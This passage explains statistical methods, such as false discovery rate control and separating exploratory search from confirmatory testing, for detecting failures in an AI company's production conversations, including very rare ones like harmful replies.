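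Exploration can tolerate false leads if a later stage removes them, as in Benjamini and Hochberg's example of drug screening. An agent could explore one part of the traffic freely, then write down an exact definition and a test for each lead. Only then would the company run its graders on the held-out part. If half the leads are false, the company wastes some grading, but it doesn't roll back a model for no reason.

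A good search can make the final test more sensitive because it leaves fewer streams to test. With 20 leads and a 10% FDR limit, BH flags a lone lead if it has at least 20 failures where 10 are expected. A stream whose failure rate has doubled reaches that number 53% of the time. If BH has to test all 1,000 streams, it catches the same doubling only 17% of the time. The search helps only if the failure is among the leads and the company can hold back enough traffic to test it.

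Using separate data to find and confirm a failure is hardest when the failure is rare. The OpenAI audit for new kinds of misbehaviour required at least 10 occurrences among 700,000 conversations. If the team had split that sample in half, it might have had five examples to notice the pattern and five to confirm it. For failures this rare, the company would do better to search all its data and confirm the pattern on later traffic.

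The company can act on individual cases before it confirms a pattern. If an agent finds three replies that help users harm themselves, those are three real failures, whatever the p-value of the pattern. The company needs a test only to claim that such replies have become more common or are concentrated in one group of users.
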